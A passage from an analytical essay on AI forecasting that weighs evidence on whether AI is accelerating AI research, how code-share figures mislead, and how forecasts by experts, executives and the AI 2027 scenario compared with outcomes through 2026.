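Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that if AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have made the researchers much more than twice as fast.

Cotra starts from the two sources of better models, more training compute and better methods. If each used to contribute half of the growth, and compute is still growing at the same rate, then methods must now improve three times as fast to double the overall rate of improvement. She uses a range of two to three because the size of the speed-up and AI's share of it are uncertain.

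Finding better methods takes both researchers' labor and computing power for experiments. Cotra assumes that the two matter equally, in the form

progress in methods = √(labor × experiment compute)

With the same compute, doubling progress then takes four times the labor, and tripling it takes nine times. She also expects ideas to get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so she settles on progress perhaps ten times as fast as today's. She describes this as each researcher living through ten days for every day that passes outside.

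The answer depends heavily on the square root. If labor counted for only a third of the result, tripling progress would take 27 times the labor. Cotra calls her estimate very uncertain but notes that it is close to what Anthropic's staff report. In informal Slack polls, they estimated that the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, double the figure they had reported a few months earlier for Claude Mythos 5.

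That agreement adds little support. METR considered the polls very weak evidence, because people answered with little effort and because speeding up individuals is not the same as speeding up a company. In May, METR (2026) had already criticised an earlier Anthropic staff survey for its sample size, framing and coarse questions, and pointed to its own research on how hard it is to get calibrated answers. For instance, the developers in METR's 2025 trial believed AI sped them up when it slowed them down. Cotra's calculation also assumes that AI caused the acceleration, so it can't be used to show that AI did.

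### The dispute over the cause

Economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano explain Anthropic's acceleration differently. According to Naam's summary of their analysis, faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of it, and how much came from AI remains an open question. Naam adds that Anthropic's public record partly reflects its catching up with rivals, which is easier than extending the lead.

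METR's findings don't fully settle whether AI caused the faster improvement in Anthropic's models. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, but a laboratory also spends money on experiments, staff, data and training environments. If Anthropic's spending on these grew faster after October 2025, its models could have improved faster even if AI had done none of the research. METR had far better data on such inputs than outsiders do, and it still attributed most of the faster improvement to AI. The passages that Anthropic removed include METR's reasons.

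Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and METR reported that the company had removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the decision in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He wrote that the details were commercially sensitive and that publishing them risked "handing out a roadmap for others to go faster", but he accepted that redacting them makes METR's work harder to check. He agreed with many of METR's conclusions but said it was hard to tell exactly how much AI was speeding up the research, and he promised a report with Anthropic's own analysis.

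Both of his explanations for the redactions are reasonable, but readers must rely on METR's judgment. METR takes no payment from AI companies for its work, though, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, they give it access to their models. METR's team disagreed about some of the findings. The conclusion about bottlenecks deserves the most caution. METR saw no sign that algorithms, computing power or data would hold back progress over the next 12 months, but it changed its view of these obstacles several times during the assessment and said it was not confident in the result.

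Evidence from OpenAI is consistent with a smaller effect. On the company's internal version of Epoch AI's index, its models have gained 16.4 points a year since August 2025, only about 17% more than the 14 points a year on the public index. TechRadar cautions that the two versions combine different benchmarks, and OpenAI's models score higher on the company's own version. Meanwhile, the work OpenAI's agents did rose elevenfold, from 0.5 to 5.7 eight-hour days per researcher per day. If agents' labor translated into progress as directly as some accounts of Anthropic suggest, gains on OpenAI's index should have accelerated more.

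Any effect at OpenAI may be delayed, since its heaviest use of agents is very recent and new methods take months to reach a finished model. OpenAI also paused some of its training in the summer for safety reasons. Alternatively, Anthropic may be ahead in using AI for research. On the available evidence, Anthropic's progress has likely sped up and AI is plausibly the main reason, but METR's estimate of AI's share is little more than an informed guess.

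### More code and slightly more software

Companies often describe their use of AI by the share of code it writes. Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. This changes how programmers work, but the share doesn't measure how much more they get done. An AI share of 80% could mean that Anthropic's programmers wrote as much code by hand as before and the total grew fivefold, or that the total stayed the same and they wrote a fifth as much by hand.

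Counts of output are more useful. In a study of 802 developers, He and colleagues found 2.09 times as many pull requests with AI. Demirer, Musolff and Yang also studied software releases. According to MIT Sloan's summary of their results, *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026), AI raised coding activity by as much as 180% but releases by only 30%, and downloads did not rise to match.

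A simple calculation shows how most of the gain can disappear on the way to a release. Suppose writing code takes 36% of the work behind each release, and deciding what to build, reviewing, testing and shipping take the rest. A rise of 180% means that coding goes 2.8 times as fast, so its part shrinks from 36 hours in every 100 to about 13. The whole release then takes 77 hours, and the same team can make 30% more of them. Even if AI wrote all the code instantly, the team could make only 56% more, the same kind of limit that applied to IBM's FORTRAN forecast. (The 180% is the largest effect that the economists found. If coding merely doubled in speed, it would have to be 46% of the work to produce the same 30%.)

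Review is the most obvious place for the extra code to pile up. Suppose a team opens 50 pull requests a week and its senior engineers can review 60. If the number of pull requests rises by He and colleagues' factor, to about 105, the backlog grows by about 45 every week. The team can let the queue grow, review less carefully, or leave some of the code unused. AI-written changes may also need more attention than the ones they replace, as the maintainers' reviews in METR's study suggest.

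Testing can also offset some of the gain. Twice as many changes bring roughly twice as many faults if the fault rate stays the same, and each new change can also conflict with other unreleased changes. Bun already had the tests to catch such problems, but a company with poor test coverage has to write tests first or find the faults after release, when they cost more to fix.

A 30% increase in releases can leave downloads almost unchanged, because people install only so many applications and have limited time to learn new features. Some of the extra releases may be projects that were not worth building when programming cost more. These can still be worthwhile, for instance as a tool for one small office, but they add less than the average release did before.

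OpenAI expects the same thing to happen in research. It wrote in September that as agents take over some tasks, the tasks hardest to automate will take up more of researchers' time and become the main limits on progress, and that computing power may also become a tighter limit. Experiments per researcher reached a record in August, but the company had also acquired much more computing power, so it could not attribute the increase to agents alone.

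These limits can change. Laboratories and software firms already use AI to review code and write tests, and a team that trusted it with both could release far more than the calculation above allows. For a forecaster, a large rise in the amount of code is therefore poor evidence that software projects are speeding up by the same amount, but they could still do so later, even if releases have risen only slightly so far.

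## Forecasts made since 2021 and how they turned out

The best-known missed forecast of recent years was also about the share of code that AI writes. In March 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said he expected AI to be writing 90% of code within three to six months, but it took longer. Many other forecasts made since 2021, especially those of test scores, underestimated how fast AI would improve. The table lists ten forecasts roughly by date, with outcomes as of November 2026. The last three run to the end of 2026, so their outcomes could still change.

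| When | Who | Forecast | Method | Outcome | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | Professional forecasters | 12.7% on MATH, a set of contest problems, by June 2022 | Judgment | 50.3% | Undershot |
| 2022 | "Superforecasters" in a tournament | 2.3% chance of AI reaching gold level at the International Mathematical Olympiad as early as it did | Judgment | Gold level in July 2025 | Undershot |
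| Start of 2025 | 421 people in a survey | Scores on five benchmarks at the end of 2025 | Trend and judgment | Two close, two higher, one lower | Mixed |
| Start of 2025 | The same 421 people | $16 billion in annualised revenue for three AI companies by the end of 2025 | Trend and judgment | $30.4 billion | Undershot |
| January 2025 | Mark Zuckerberg, head of Meta | AI able to act as a mid-level engineer, probably in 2025 | Company target | Not in 2025 | Overshot |
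| March 2025 | Dario Amodei | AI writes 90% of code by September 2025 at the latest | Judgment from inside a company | About half of merged code at Anthropic in October | Overshot |
| April 2025 | *AI 2027* | A dated path to full coding automation in 2027 | Trend and judgment | About 65% of the predicted pace in 2025 | Overshot |
| Late 2025 | A panel of AI experts | 14% on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard) in 2026 | Judgment | At least 33% | Undershot |
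| January 2026 | Ajeya Cotra | 50% time horizon of 24 hours by the end of 2026 | Trend, adjusted by judgment | About a working week by September | Undershot |
| For 2026 | Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher | AI progress speeds up 1.15 to 1.3 times | Judgment | About 2 times at Anthropic, by METR's estimate | Undershot, if METR is right |

### Test scores

Jacob Steinhardt, a Berkeley computer scientist whose group created the MATH benchmark, commissioned the 2021 forecasts from Hypermind, a platform that pays people for accurate predictions. The best model at the time solved 6.9% of the problems. The forecasters expected the top score to reach 12.7% by the end of June 2022 and a little over 50% by June 2025, which Steinhardt thought surprisingly high. At least one person had told his group that the benchmark was pointless because it was so far beyond what models could do. But *AI forecasting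 one year in* (Steinhardt, 2022) reports that a model scored 50.3% within the first year.

That result came out on the day the forecast closed. If it had come out a day later, the best score at closing would have been about 7%, and the forecast of 12.7% would have been too high. The size of a forecast's error at any one date can therefore be a matter of luck. The longer-range forecast was more clearly wrong, since a score the forecasters expected in 2025 was reached three years early.

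A more expensive forecast of the MATH score did little better. Steinhardt paid Samotsvety, a group with a good forecasting record, about $2,500 to predict the score in 2026, and the group gave only about a 25% chance of a score above 50.3%. The Hypermind forecasters also expected too little progress on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exams, predicting 57% when the best model reached 68%. But they expected too much progress on a test of whether image-recognition systems can withstand pictures altered to fool them.

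Forecasts improved once people had seen such a jump. Steinhardt made his own predictions for MATH and MMLU scores in June 2023, and both results fell well within his range. *AI forecasting two years in* (Steinhardt, 2023) reports that the MATH score, 69.6%, was slightly below his median forecast and the MMLU score was slightly above his median for that benchmark. The crowd on the forecasting site Metaculus did about as well. Steinhardt had listed possible sources of improvement on MATH, such as larger models, and estimated the gain from each. He forgot that future models would also train on more data, but most of the improvements he listed happened.

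The olympiad forecast comes from a 2022 tournament for 169 subject experts and superforecasters, who are generalists with strong forecasting records. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the tournament's first results. Superforecasters had given an average probability of 9.7% to the actual outcomes for the olympiad and three benchmarks, including MATH and MMLU, while experts had given 24.6%. The forecasters were not pessimistic about technology in general, since they expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 to $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and it cost $7.50.

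On all 38 questions with known answers, individual forecasters failed to beat a formula that extended the current trend. This is only limited support for extrapolation, because many of the questions concerned slow-moving quantities or rare events. The forecasters also failed to beat a formula that assumed nothing would change, and that formula would have predicted AI scores poorly.

The institute later asked a panel of AI experts to forecast AI scores on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a test of difficult programming problems. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports a median forecast of 14% for 2026 and 33% for the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% within weeks of the survey closing, about five years earlier than the experts expected.

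But one reader pointed out that the test had only 15 problems. GPT-5.2 solved five. The previous leaders had solved one each, and three between them. The experts' forecast of 14% amounts to about two problems. With so few problems, five successes are compatible with a true success rate between 12% and 62%. The experts were wrong about the score, but the size of their error is weak evidence of how much better the model was at programming.

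### Forecasts by people who expected fast progress

People who follow AI closely and expect it to advance quickly have predicted scores much more accurately. AI Digest surveyed 421 people around the start of 2025. Most had some experience in the field, and half expected AI to outperform human workers at every task by 2030. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compares their median forecasts with what happened.

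| Measure | When they forecast | Median forecast | End of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research problems; 1 matches a strong human solution) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 72% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Combined revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
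| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | About 0.4% | 2% | About 0.6% |

(The starting scores for three of the benchmarks include OpenAI's o3, which appeared while the survey was open. Some people had answered before they knew of it.)

Forecasts for SWE-bench Verified may have been too high partly because some of the benchmark's problems are faulty. Many respondents expected the score to climb quickly to about 90%, as benchmark scores often do once they start rising. But the models that Epoch AI had run on the benchmark had together solved only 87% of its problems. Epoch AI estimated that 5 to 10% of the problems were faulty, so it doubted that they were holding scores down. OpenAI's later audit implied that at least 16% were faulty, which makes a ceiling below 88% more plausible.

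Epoch AI was most struck that the revenue forecasts were too low, because AI enthusiasts are usually accused of exaggerating its economic effects. The survey's starting figure was out of date because it used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024. A better figure for the end of that year is $6.4 billion. Many respondents expected revenue to double or triple, which would have brought it to at most $19.2 billion even from the corrected figure, but it grew almost fivefold.

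Forecasters who expected human-level AI by 2030 predicted the next year's scores about as accurately overall as those who expected it later. People can agree on how fast scores will rise and still disagree about how well those scores reflect performance on real work.

### Cotra's 24-hour horizon

In January 2026, METR's long-run trend implied a time horizon of a little under 20 hours by the end of the year. Cotra forecast 24 hours because recent growth might have been faster, and gave a range of 15 to 40 hours, with a 20% chance of a result on either side. By early March, in *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, she considered the forecast much too conservative because Claude Opus 4.6 was already halfway to 24 hours. Of the 19 software tasks in METR's data that were longer than eight hours, the model had solved 14 at least once, but only four reliably.

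Her new guess was over 100 hours. In September, GPT-6 Astra's horizon was about 40 hours, or a working week, which is at the top of her January range. If the horizon keeps doubling every 3.6 months, it will be about 85 hours at the end of December, far above her first median and slightly below her second. The revision was therefore a large improvement, even though the Opus 4.6 estimate behind it was very noisy. In January she had also forecast an Epoch Capabilities Index of 169 by the end of the year, which continued the existing trend. That forecast looks close, since GPT-6 Astra scored 167 in September.

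Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* is a pure extrapolation with the same problem. Written in late 2025, it extended METR's long-run trend to a 50% horizon of 16 hours and an 80% horizon of 3 hours at the end of 2026. Claude Mythos Preview had reached both by spring 2026. Cotra and Redwood were right to expect exponential growth, but they started from a growth rate that was already out of date.

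Cotra also doubts that the horizon will remain a useful measure beyond a week or two of work. A one-hour debugging job is hard to share among several people because each step depends on the last, but a project of many months usually breaks down into pieces that take a few weeks each. In the extreme case, agents that could consistently do 80-hour tasks could keep making progress on projects of any size, with some of them acting as managers. She thinks this probably won't fully work, since dividing a six-month project precisely enough for workers who can't see the whole might take two months. If she is right about the measure, a company could learn little from a forecast of the horizon about which projects it could hand over.

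### What counts as 90% of the code

Amodei's forecast shows how much a verdict can depend on wording. In *Tech leaders at Anthropic, IBM, and Meta warn that AI is coming*, Fore (2025) reported that he meant 90% of all code produced. By that standard he was clearly wrong. After six months, The Information asked Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, to grade the forecast, and Claude gave it an F.

Amodei disagreed, saying in an interview that the forecast was "absolutely true" within Anthropic and some of the companies it works with. Asked whether AI was writing 90% of all Anthropic's code, he said it was on many teams, but not uniformly. Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* (2025) charitably applied the forecast only to Anthropic. Its estimates for October 2025, a month after the deadline, lead to different conclusions depending on what counts as "code".

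| What counts | AI's share | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Code merged on some teams | About 90% | Correct, but for a minority of teams |
| All useful code, including scripts that run once | Probably closer to 90% than to 50% | Arguable |
| All code merged at Anthropic | About 50% | Wrong |
| All professional software | Lower still | Wrong |

Redwood chose merged code, which is what people usually mean by the code an engineer has written. Going from 50% to 90% would require people's share of the code to fall fivefold, from a half to a tenth.

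Anthropic got close later, but its figures differ. Boris Cherny, who created its coding agent, said in January 2026 that "pretty much 100%" of the company's code was AI-generated, according to Fortune (2026). Anthropic's official figure for May was more than 80% of merged code. The two figures are compatible only if Cherny was counting differently or speaking loosely.

Redwood expected AI to be writing 90% of merged code 9 to 15 months after Amodei's forecast, which would make him three to nine months late. That error is large for a six-month forecast but small compared with Herbert Simon's. It is also weak evidence about Amodei's judgment. If "three to six months" meant roughly a 65% chance of success within six months, he should have expected to miss about one time in three. Amodei later claimed that the forecast had come true, which is harder to defend.

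The second half of the statement can't be scored because, as Redwood Research points out, Amodei said only that AI might be writing practically all code after 12 months. He also said that programmers would still have to decide what a program should do and make the main design decisions, so he was not forecasting the automation of software engineering. He came much closer to forecasting that in January 2026, when he suggested that AI might handle most software engineering work within six to twelve months, a period that ends in January 2027.

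### Zuckerberg's mid-level engineer

Mark Zuckerberg's forecast was about a job, which involves much more than writing a share of the code. Fortune (2025) quotes him as saying that Meta and its competitors would "probably in 2025" have an AI that could "effectively be a sort of mid-level engineer" able to write code. Nobody defined "sort of", and by the end of 2025 AI could write code as well as a mid-level engineer on some short tasks. But Claude Opus 4.5, among the best models available then, had an 80% horizon of only 27 minutes. A mid-level engineer has to work for much longer than that without being checked, so the forecast was too optimistic if it meant that AI could do the job itself.

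In April 2025 Zuckerberg made a different forecast, that AI would write most of the code within 12 to 18 months. Engadget's *Mark Zuckerberg 'predicts' AI will write most of Meta's code* (2025) accused him of moving the goalposts. The new forecast was easier to meet in one way, since an AI can write most of the code without doing most of the job. Anthropic's AI reached that share in time, but Zuckerberg's forecast was about Meta, and he also expected the code to be better than a very good engineer's.

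In *Meta's Zuckerberg says AI agent tech progressing slower than expected*, Paul and Rozen reported from a recording of a staff meeting that by July 2026 agents had not progressed as quickly as Zuckerberg expected. The Next Web's *Zuckerberg says Meta's AI agent progress is slower than expected* quotes him as referring to "at least the last four months", which followed a reorganisation of Meta's AI work.

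His remark is often useful to sceptics, but it doesn't directly test what he said in 2025. It covers only a few months and may reflect Meta more than AI in general. METR's measurements of the leading models showed no slowdown over the same period. Still, the remark suggests that a company can plan around faster agents and not get the practical results it wanted.

### AI 2027 at two-thirds speed

*AI 2027* was much more specific than the executives' forecasts. It depicted AI taking over all coding and then reaching superintelligence during 2027, and it included numerical predictions. According to AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), its timeline was close to the median forecast that Daniel Kokotajlo, its lead author, held when the writing began. It is therefore reasonable to grade the scenario as a forecast, although no one should expect every detail of such a long story to come true. Kokotajlo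 has since moved his forecast to later dates.

*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), the AI Futures Project's assessment of its own scenario, compares the actual pace of change in each quantity with the predicted pace, so that 1 means on schedule and 0.5 means half as fast. The scenario predicted that the best SWE-bench Verified score would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. The actual score reached 74.5%, a gain of 2.5 points rather than 13, or about a fifth of the predicted progress. OpenAI's annualised revenue was ahead of schedule, at about $20 billion against a predicted $18 billion, while its valuation reached $500 billion about four months late.

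Their overall figure of roughly 65% is an average across categories such as computing power and revenue. Weighting all 15 predictions equally gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%, but seven of the 15 are about computing power, which mostly grew on schedule. They prefer the lower figure because they care more about what AI can do with a given amount of computing power.

The score for time horizons depends on the version of the forecast used. The 80% horizon was growing at 1.04 times the speed predicted by a central path from the model behind the scenario. But the originally published graph contained an error and showed a steeper curve, and the horizon was growing at 0.66 times the speed predicted by that curve.

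The weakest score, 17%, was for how much AI speeds up AI research. In a reply on Second Thoughts, a member of the AI 2027 side explained that this score mostly reflects a lower estimate of how much AI was already helping at the start. The scenario came out before METR published its trial in which AI slowed developers down, and AI Futures Project now thinks its estimate for early 2025 was too high. Overestimating the starting point is a different error from predicting that AI's contribution would grow too fast.

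Late 2026 is a harder test, because the scenario's curve bends upwards. Its central path reaches an 80% horizon of about three working weeks, or 120 hours, by the end of the year. If GPT-6 Astra's 80% horizon is about eight hours, as its 50% horizon suggests, one more doubling at the current pace would bring the leading model to about 17 hours. The scenario's forecast for the 80% horizon, which had recently looked exactly right, would then be about seven times too high.

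*AI 2027* predicted that AI would be making software research 1.9 times as fast by the end of 2026, and actual progress may have caught up with that prediction. In its assessment of Anthropic, METR estimated a similar acceleration in model capabilities, and Zvi reads this as several months ahead of the scenario. The two quantities differ because METR attributed only part of the acceleration to AI.

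At 65% of the original pace, the step from automated coding to superintelligence would take place between late 2027 and mid-2029. After checking the numbers, the forecasters moved this to between mid-2028 and mid-2030 because they expect growth in computing power and staff to slow.

### Scores and automation compared

Most of the score forecasts in the first table were too low, and the two executives' automation forecasts were too high. Different people made the two sets of forecasts, so the contrast may reflect who made them rather than a general tendency to underestimate benchmark scores and overestimate automation. Amodei and Zuckerberg run companies that benefit from high expectations, while most of the people who underestimated scores were not selling AI. Forecasts by people who predicted both kinds of progress are a fairer test.

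In January 2026, Cotra named an easier and a harder task in each of five areas. She thought AI had about an 80% chance of doing each easier task by the end of the year and a 20% chance of doing each harder one. By mid-August, she judged in *Hurtling through 2026* (Cotra, 2026) that AI's progress in mathematics was well ahead of her forecasts. AI had earned a perfect score at the International Mathematical Olympiad and found checkable proofs or counterexamples for more than a dozen open questions.

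Progress in logistics, the slowest of Cotra's five areas, roughly matched her forecast. AI was nowhere near organising a 100-guest wedding without help, and it was doubtful that it could manage even a child's birthday party. Cotra found this odd, because AI already seemed to have every skill that a party requires. She thought a wedding would expose agents' poor reliability and judgment. Across all five areas, milestones were arriving 30 to 50% faster than she had expected. She noted that tasks that are easy to specify, as hers had to be, also tend to be easier for AI.

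Kokotajlo's earlier scenario, "What 2026 Looks Like" (2021), shows a similar split. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, by one of his later co-authors, praises the scenario's accuracy. AI beat people at Diplomacy, a board game with set rules and a winner, in 2022, three years earlier than he had predicted. But the rise he expected in AI-generated propaganda, which has to change how people behave, had not materialised.

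Both the survey respondents and *AI 2027* underestimated revenue, the most direct economic measure in these forecasts. Epoch AI notes this as an exception to a remark by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who said that models become impressive as fast as optimists predict but useful only as fast as sceptics predict. Most of the survey results support his remark.

Greenblatt expected AI to speed up research by at most 1.3 times in 2026, and METR's own team did not expect a substantial speed-up, according to Zvi. If METR's estimate of about 2 times is right, people who follow AI research closely underestimated how much AI would speed it up. This conclusion is provisional because the low end of METR's range is 1.3, the most Greenblatt expected.

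Revenue and research speed can both rise while AI agents still need supervision, because customers can pay for such agents and researchers can work faster with them. The executives' forecasts failed where AI had to replace people's work almost completely, by writing nearly all of their code or doing an engineer's whole job. Whether AI had to replace people almost completely explains most of the cases better than whether a forecast was about scores or the economy, though there are exceptions. *AI 2027* overestimated how much AI was helping researchers in early 2025, and the developers in METR's trial overestimated how much it was helping them.

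### A small and famous sample

Ten forecasts are too few to establish how often such forecasts fail, and these ten are mostly well known. A chief executive's bold claim attracts attention, and again when it fails, much more than a dull forecast that comes true. The results also aren't fully independent, since the same wave of progress in mathematics contributed to several of the undershoots, and two rows of the table come from one survey.

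The pattern weakens further when less famous forecasts are included. *2025 in AI predictions* reviews many such claims. In one, a person gave a 60% chance that an OpenAI reasoning model would solve a Millennium Prize problem in mathematics during 2025. Another person said he would bet up to $100,000 that, by the end of that year, AI would prove theorems in a proof assistant as competently as he could. The reviewer marked both as wrong. Both overestimated progress in mathematics, the subject in which test scores most often exceeded forecasters' expectations.

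Some of the most ambitious forecasts are also still open. Anthropic has said it expects AI that matches Nobel Prize winners across most fields in late 2026 or early 2027. Redwood Research thought this was about 6% likely and proposed counting the forecast as wrong if it had clearly not come true by July 2027.

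## Why forecasters choose smooth curves

Forecasters keep extending trends partly because some have lasted far longer than the people who first noticed them predicted. The usual example is Moore's law. In 1965 the chip engineer Gordon Moore saw from a handful of data points that the number of components on a chip had roughly doubled every year since 1959, and he predicted that this would continue for ten more years. In 1975 he lengthened the predicted doubling time to two years, and growth then stayed close to exponential for decades.

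But Moore's law is famous because it lasted, so it is a poor guide to how long a typical exponential lasts. *The case for multi-decade AI timelines* (Erdil, 2025) gives the example of Internet companies, whose worldwide revenue doubled every year on average during the 1990s, from under $1 billion to $800 billion. Since 2000 it has doubled at most twice, after inflation. A forecaster who extended the trend in 2000 would have been badly wrong, despite having ten years of data, more than METR's series covers today.

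Even a trend that continues can stop producing the benefit people wanted from it. Until the mid-2000s, smaller transistors also allowed faster clock speeds, so ordinary programs ran faster on each new generation of chips. Then clock speeds stalled while the number of components kept rising. Anyone who had used Moore's law to predict both would have correctly forecast the number of components but overestimated how fast a program written for one processor would run. Benchmark scores could similarly keep rising without a matching rise in automation.

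### Limits on wishful thinking

A fitted line has only two numbers, a level and a slope, and anyone can check them. It is therefore less affected by hope or fear than an expert's estimate of when AI will replace programmers. In the 2022 forecasting tournament, individual forecasters could not beat a formula that extended the trend.

Forecasters still have to choose which trend to extrapolate. Erdil points out that no benchmark measures how much remote work AI can automate, and that extrapolating labour's share of the American economy would give a date a century or more away. Choices within a model also affect the forecast. When the AI Futures Project rebuilt its model in December 2025, its forecast date for full automation of coding moved about three to five years later (*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*, 2025). Much of the shift came from assuming that AI would speed up research less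 before it fully automated coding. Changing the project's difficulty parameter, d, can move dates by even more.

An error in the starting level shifts the forecast date much less. A tenfold error is 3.3 doublings, which shifts the date by 23 months at seven months per doubling and by only 12 months at 3.6. Ho (2025), in *Where's my ten minute AGI?*, also puts more weight on METR's doubling time than on the horizon itself, but for a different reason: horizons depend heavily on the kind of task and the success rate required.

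Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, make a forecast that shows the same effect without using time horizons. They extrapolate uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers at the leading companies. If U is today's uplift, U* is the uplift at which AI can take over coding, and the quantity (uplift − 1) doubles every D months, then

months to go = D · log2((U* − 1) / (U − 1))

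Daniel Kokotajlo's median estimates are U = 2, U* = 20 and D = 5. They imply 4.2 doublings, which would take 21 months and end in May 2028. His rough lower bound for U is 1.04, from METR's second experiment with developers. With that value, today's benefit is one twenty-fifth as large, but the date moves only to about April 2030. Doubling D to ten months would delay the date by nearly as much.

The arithmetic is right, but it can make the uncertainty seem smaller than it is. A two-year error looks minor beside a trend that began in 2019, but it more than doubles an expected wait of 21 months.

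### How tests make progress look smooth

Naam argues that mechanical grading selects for cut-and-dried tasks, even within computer science. *The “Length” of “Horizons”*, a forum post critical of METR's measure, explains that such tasks are unusual because somebody must know exactly what counts as a solution before writing an automatic test. This rules out problems where most of the difficulty is working out what a solution would be. The remaining tasks tend to be easier because their solutions are closer to existing knowledge and developers can train a model against the known criteria until it does well. The post compares forecasting transformative AI from these tasks to predicting a moon landing from Stone Age canoeing records.

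In the comments, one reader replied that METR had found an empirical regularity, which doesn't need a theory behind it. The reader compared it to scaling laws, the finding that a language model's prediction errors fall predictably as developers scale it up. Nobody had a first-principles reason to expect scaling to produce such a wide range of abilities, but it did. METR had also found a similar rate of progress on its messier tasks.

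Testing AI on tasks chosen because a program can grade them almost certainly makes it look more capable than it is on ordinary work. Nobody knows whether this also exaggerates the rate of progress, because there aren't several years of scores on tasks that a program can't grade.

Benchmark authors also tend to write tasks that models can nearly do, according to METR's note on limitations, so scores can rise steadily for years while models make no progress on the kinds of work that benchmarks leave out.

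Averaging hides jumps. A model may go from failing a task to passing it almost overnight, but a score averaged over hundreds of tasks rises gradually. Jobs don't work like averages, since one missing skill can keep a person employed. Suppose every job needs ten skills, and AI masters skills in random order. When it has half of all skills, it can do about 0.1% of jobs completely. At 90% of skills it can do 35% of jobs, and at 99% it can do 90%. Automation would therefore come later than the average score suggests, and then much more suddenly. (The effect would be weaker in practice, because companies can redesign jobs around the skills AI lacks.)

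The logarithmic axis also makes errors look small. A chart that runs from 2 seconds to 40 hours spans about 16 doublings, so a factor-of-two error in a horizon moves the point by only 6% of the chart's height. For someone deciding whether to hand over a day's work, the same error could mean that the true horizon is four hours instead of eight.

### From finished tasks to replaced work

Many forecasters don't state the largest step in their forecasts, which is from a model's horizon on software tasks to its ability to do real work. In May 2025, when the best models had horizons of about an hour, Ho asked why people still wrote their own emails, when most emails take far less time. He answered that a horizon on software tasks may not carry over to other work, that real work often needs success rates of 95% or more, and that the AI lacks context. To answer an email about a project, it might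 need to know what two people said over lunch and how the recipient likes to be addressed. Supplying that context would mean recording much of people's daily lives.

Malo, Yu and Qiu (2026) are more careful than most forecasters of automation. In *The Customer Is the Builder*, they ask whether companies will stop buying software and build it with AI instead, and they avoid the hidden step by splitting their argument into claims that could each be wrong independently. Agents are completing longer tasks and people are creating more software, but the evidence on purchases is mixed. In one survey, 32% of respondents said their organisation had forgone at least one software purchase because it could build what it needed, yet purchased software gained a larger share of American investment. They also list what would count against each claim, such as a lengthening doubling time or unchanged purchasing,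 and call their projections "an extrapolation, not a forecast of customer switching".

### Fallacies and incentives

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a long-standing critic of AI research, blamed overconfident forecasts on the "first-step fallacy" that *Fortune* described in 1982. His brother Stuart compared the fallacy to claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree had made progress towards landing on the moon.

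Chess is good evidence for this. Some researchers thought that mastering it would lead to general intelligence. Ho cites Tamay Besiroglu's rough calculation that a time-horizon analysis of chess would have given computers horizons of hours or days in the early 1990s, when they could do almost nothing else that took a person that long. But language models' success on tasks that take a person a few seconds was a step towards tasks that take an hour, and then a week. The fallacy is therefore a poor explanation for forecasts that stay within well-specified programming, but a better warning about forecasts that extend from programming to research judgment or running a company.

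The planning fallacy is people's tendency to underestimate how long their own projects will take, even when they know that similar projects ran late. In a 1994 study by Roger Buehler, Dale Griffin and Michael Ross, students expected to finish their theses in 34 days on average and took about 55. The FORTRAN team, which always thought its compiler was six months away, is a clear example. Executives forecasting their own companies' products may make the same mistake.

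The planning fallacy can't explain the many forecasts that were too slow, such as those for mathematics scores and revenue. It also fits poorly with forecasts by outsiders, who are not planning anything. The standard remedy is to look at how long similar projects took, and extending a measured trend is one way to do that. Extrapolation therefore partly protects against the planning fallacy, provided that the past data measure the thing being forecast.

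Company incentives are the third common explanation. Executives have reasons to promise fast progress to investors and recruits, and both Amodei's and Zuckerberg's forecasts were too early. But *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) reviews forecasts covering 18 months and finds that company leaders were only a little too optimistic, while superforecasters and the public predicted much slower progress than occurred. Todd suggests reading a leader's "six months" as 6 to 18 months. An error of up to a year is small, but it can triple the predicted time, and the same proportional error in a five-year forecast would be ten years.

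It is hard to tell whether leaders of AI companies predict fast progress because of their incentives, because they see models before anyone else, or because people who expect fast progress are more likely to join an AI company. The AI Futures Project doesn't sell AI, yet its forecast dates are among the earliest. Incentives may well explain some executives' promises, but they can't be the main reason so many people expect automation soon.

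### Two essays from Epoch AI

Ege Erdil, then a researcher at Epoch AI, published two essays in spring 2025 that seem to conflict. In *What AI can currently do is not the story*, Erdil (2025) argues that people underestimate AI when they extrapolate from its current abilities. He accepts that this method is often better for tasks that AI can already do to some degree. But he argues that it fails for tasks that AI can't yet do at all, and he expects most of the economic gains to come from those.

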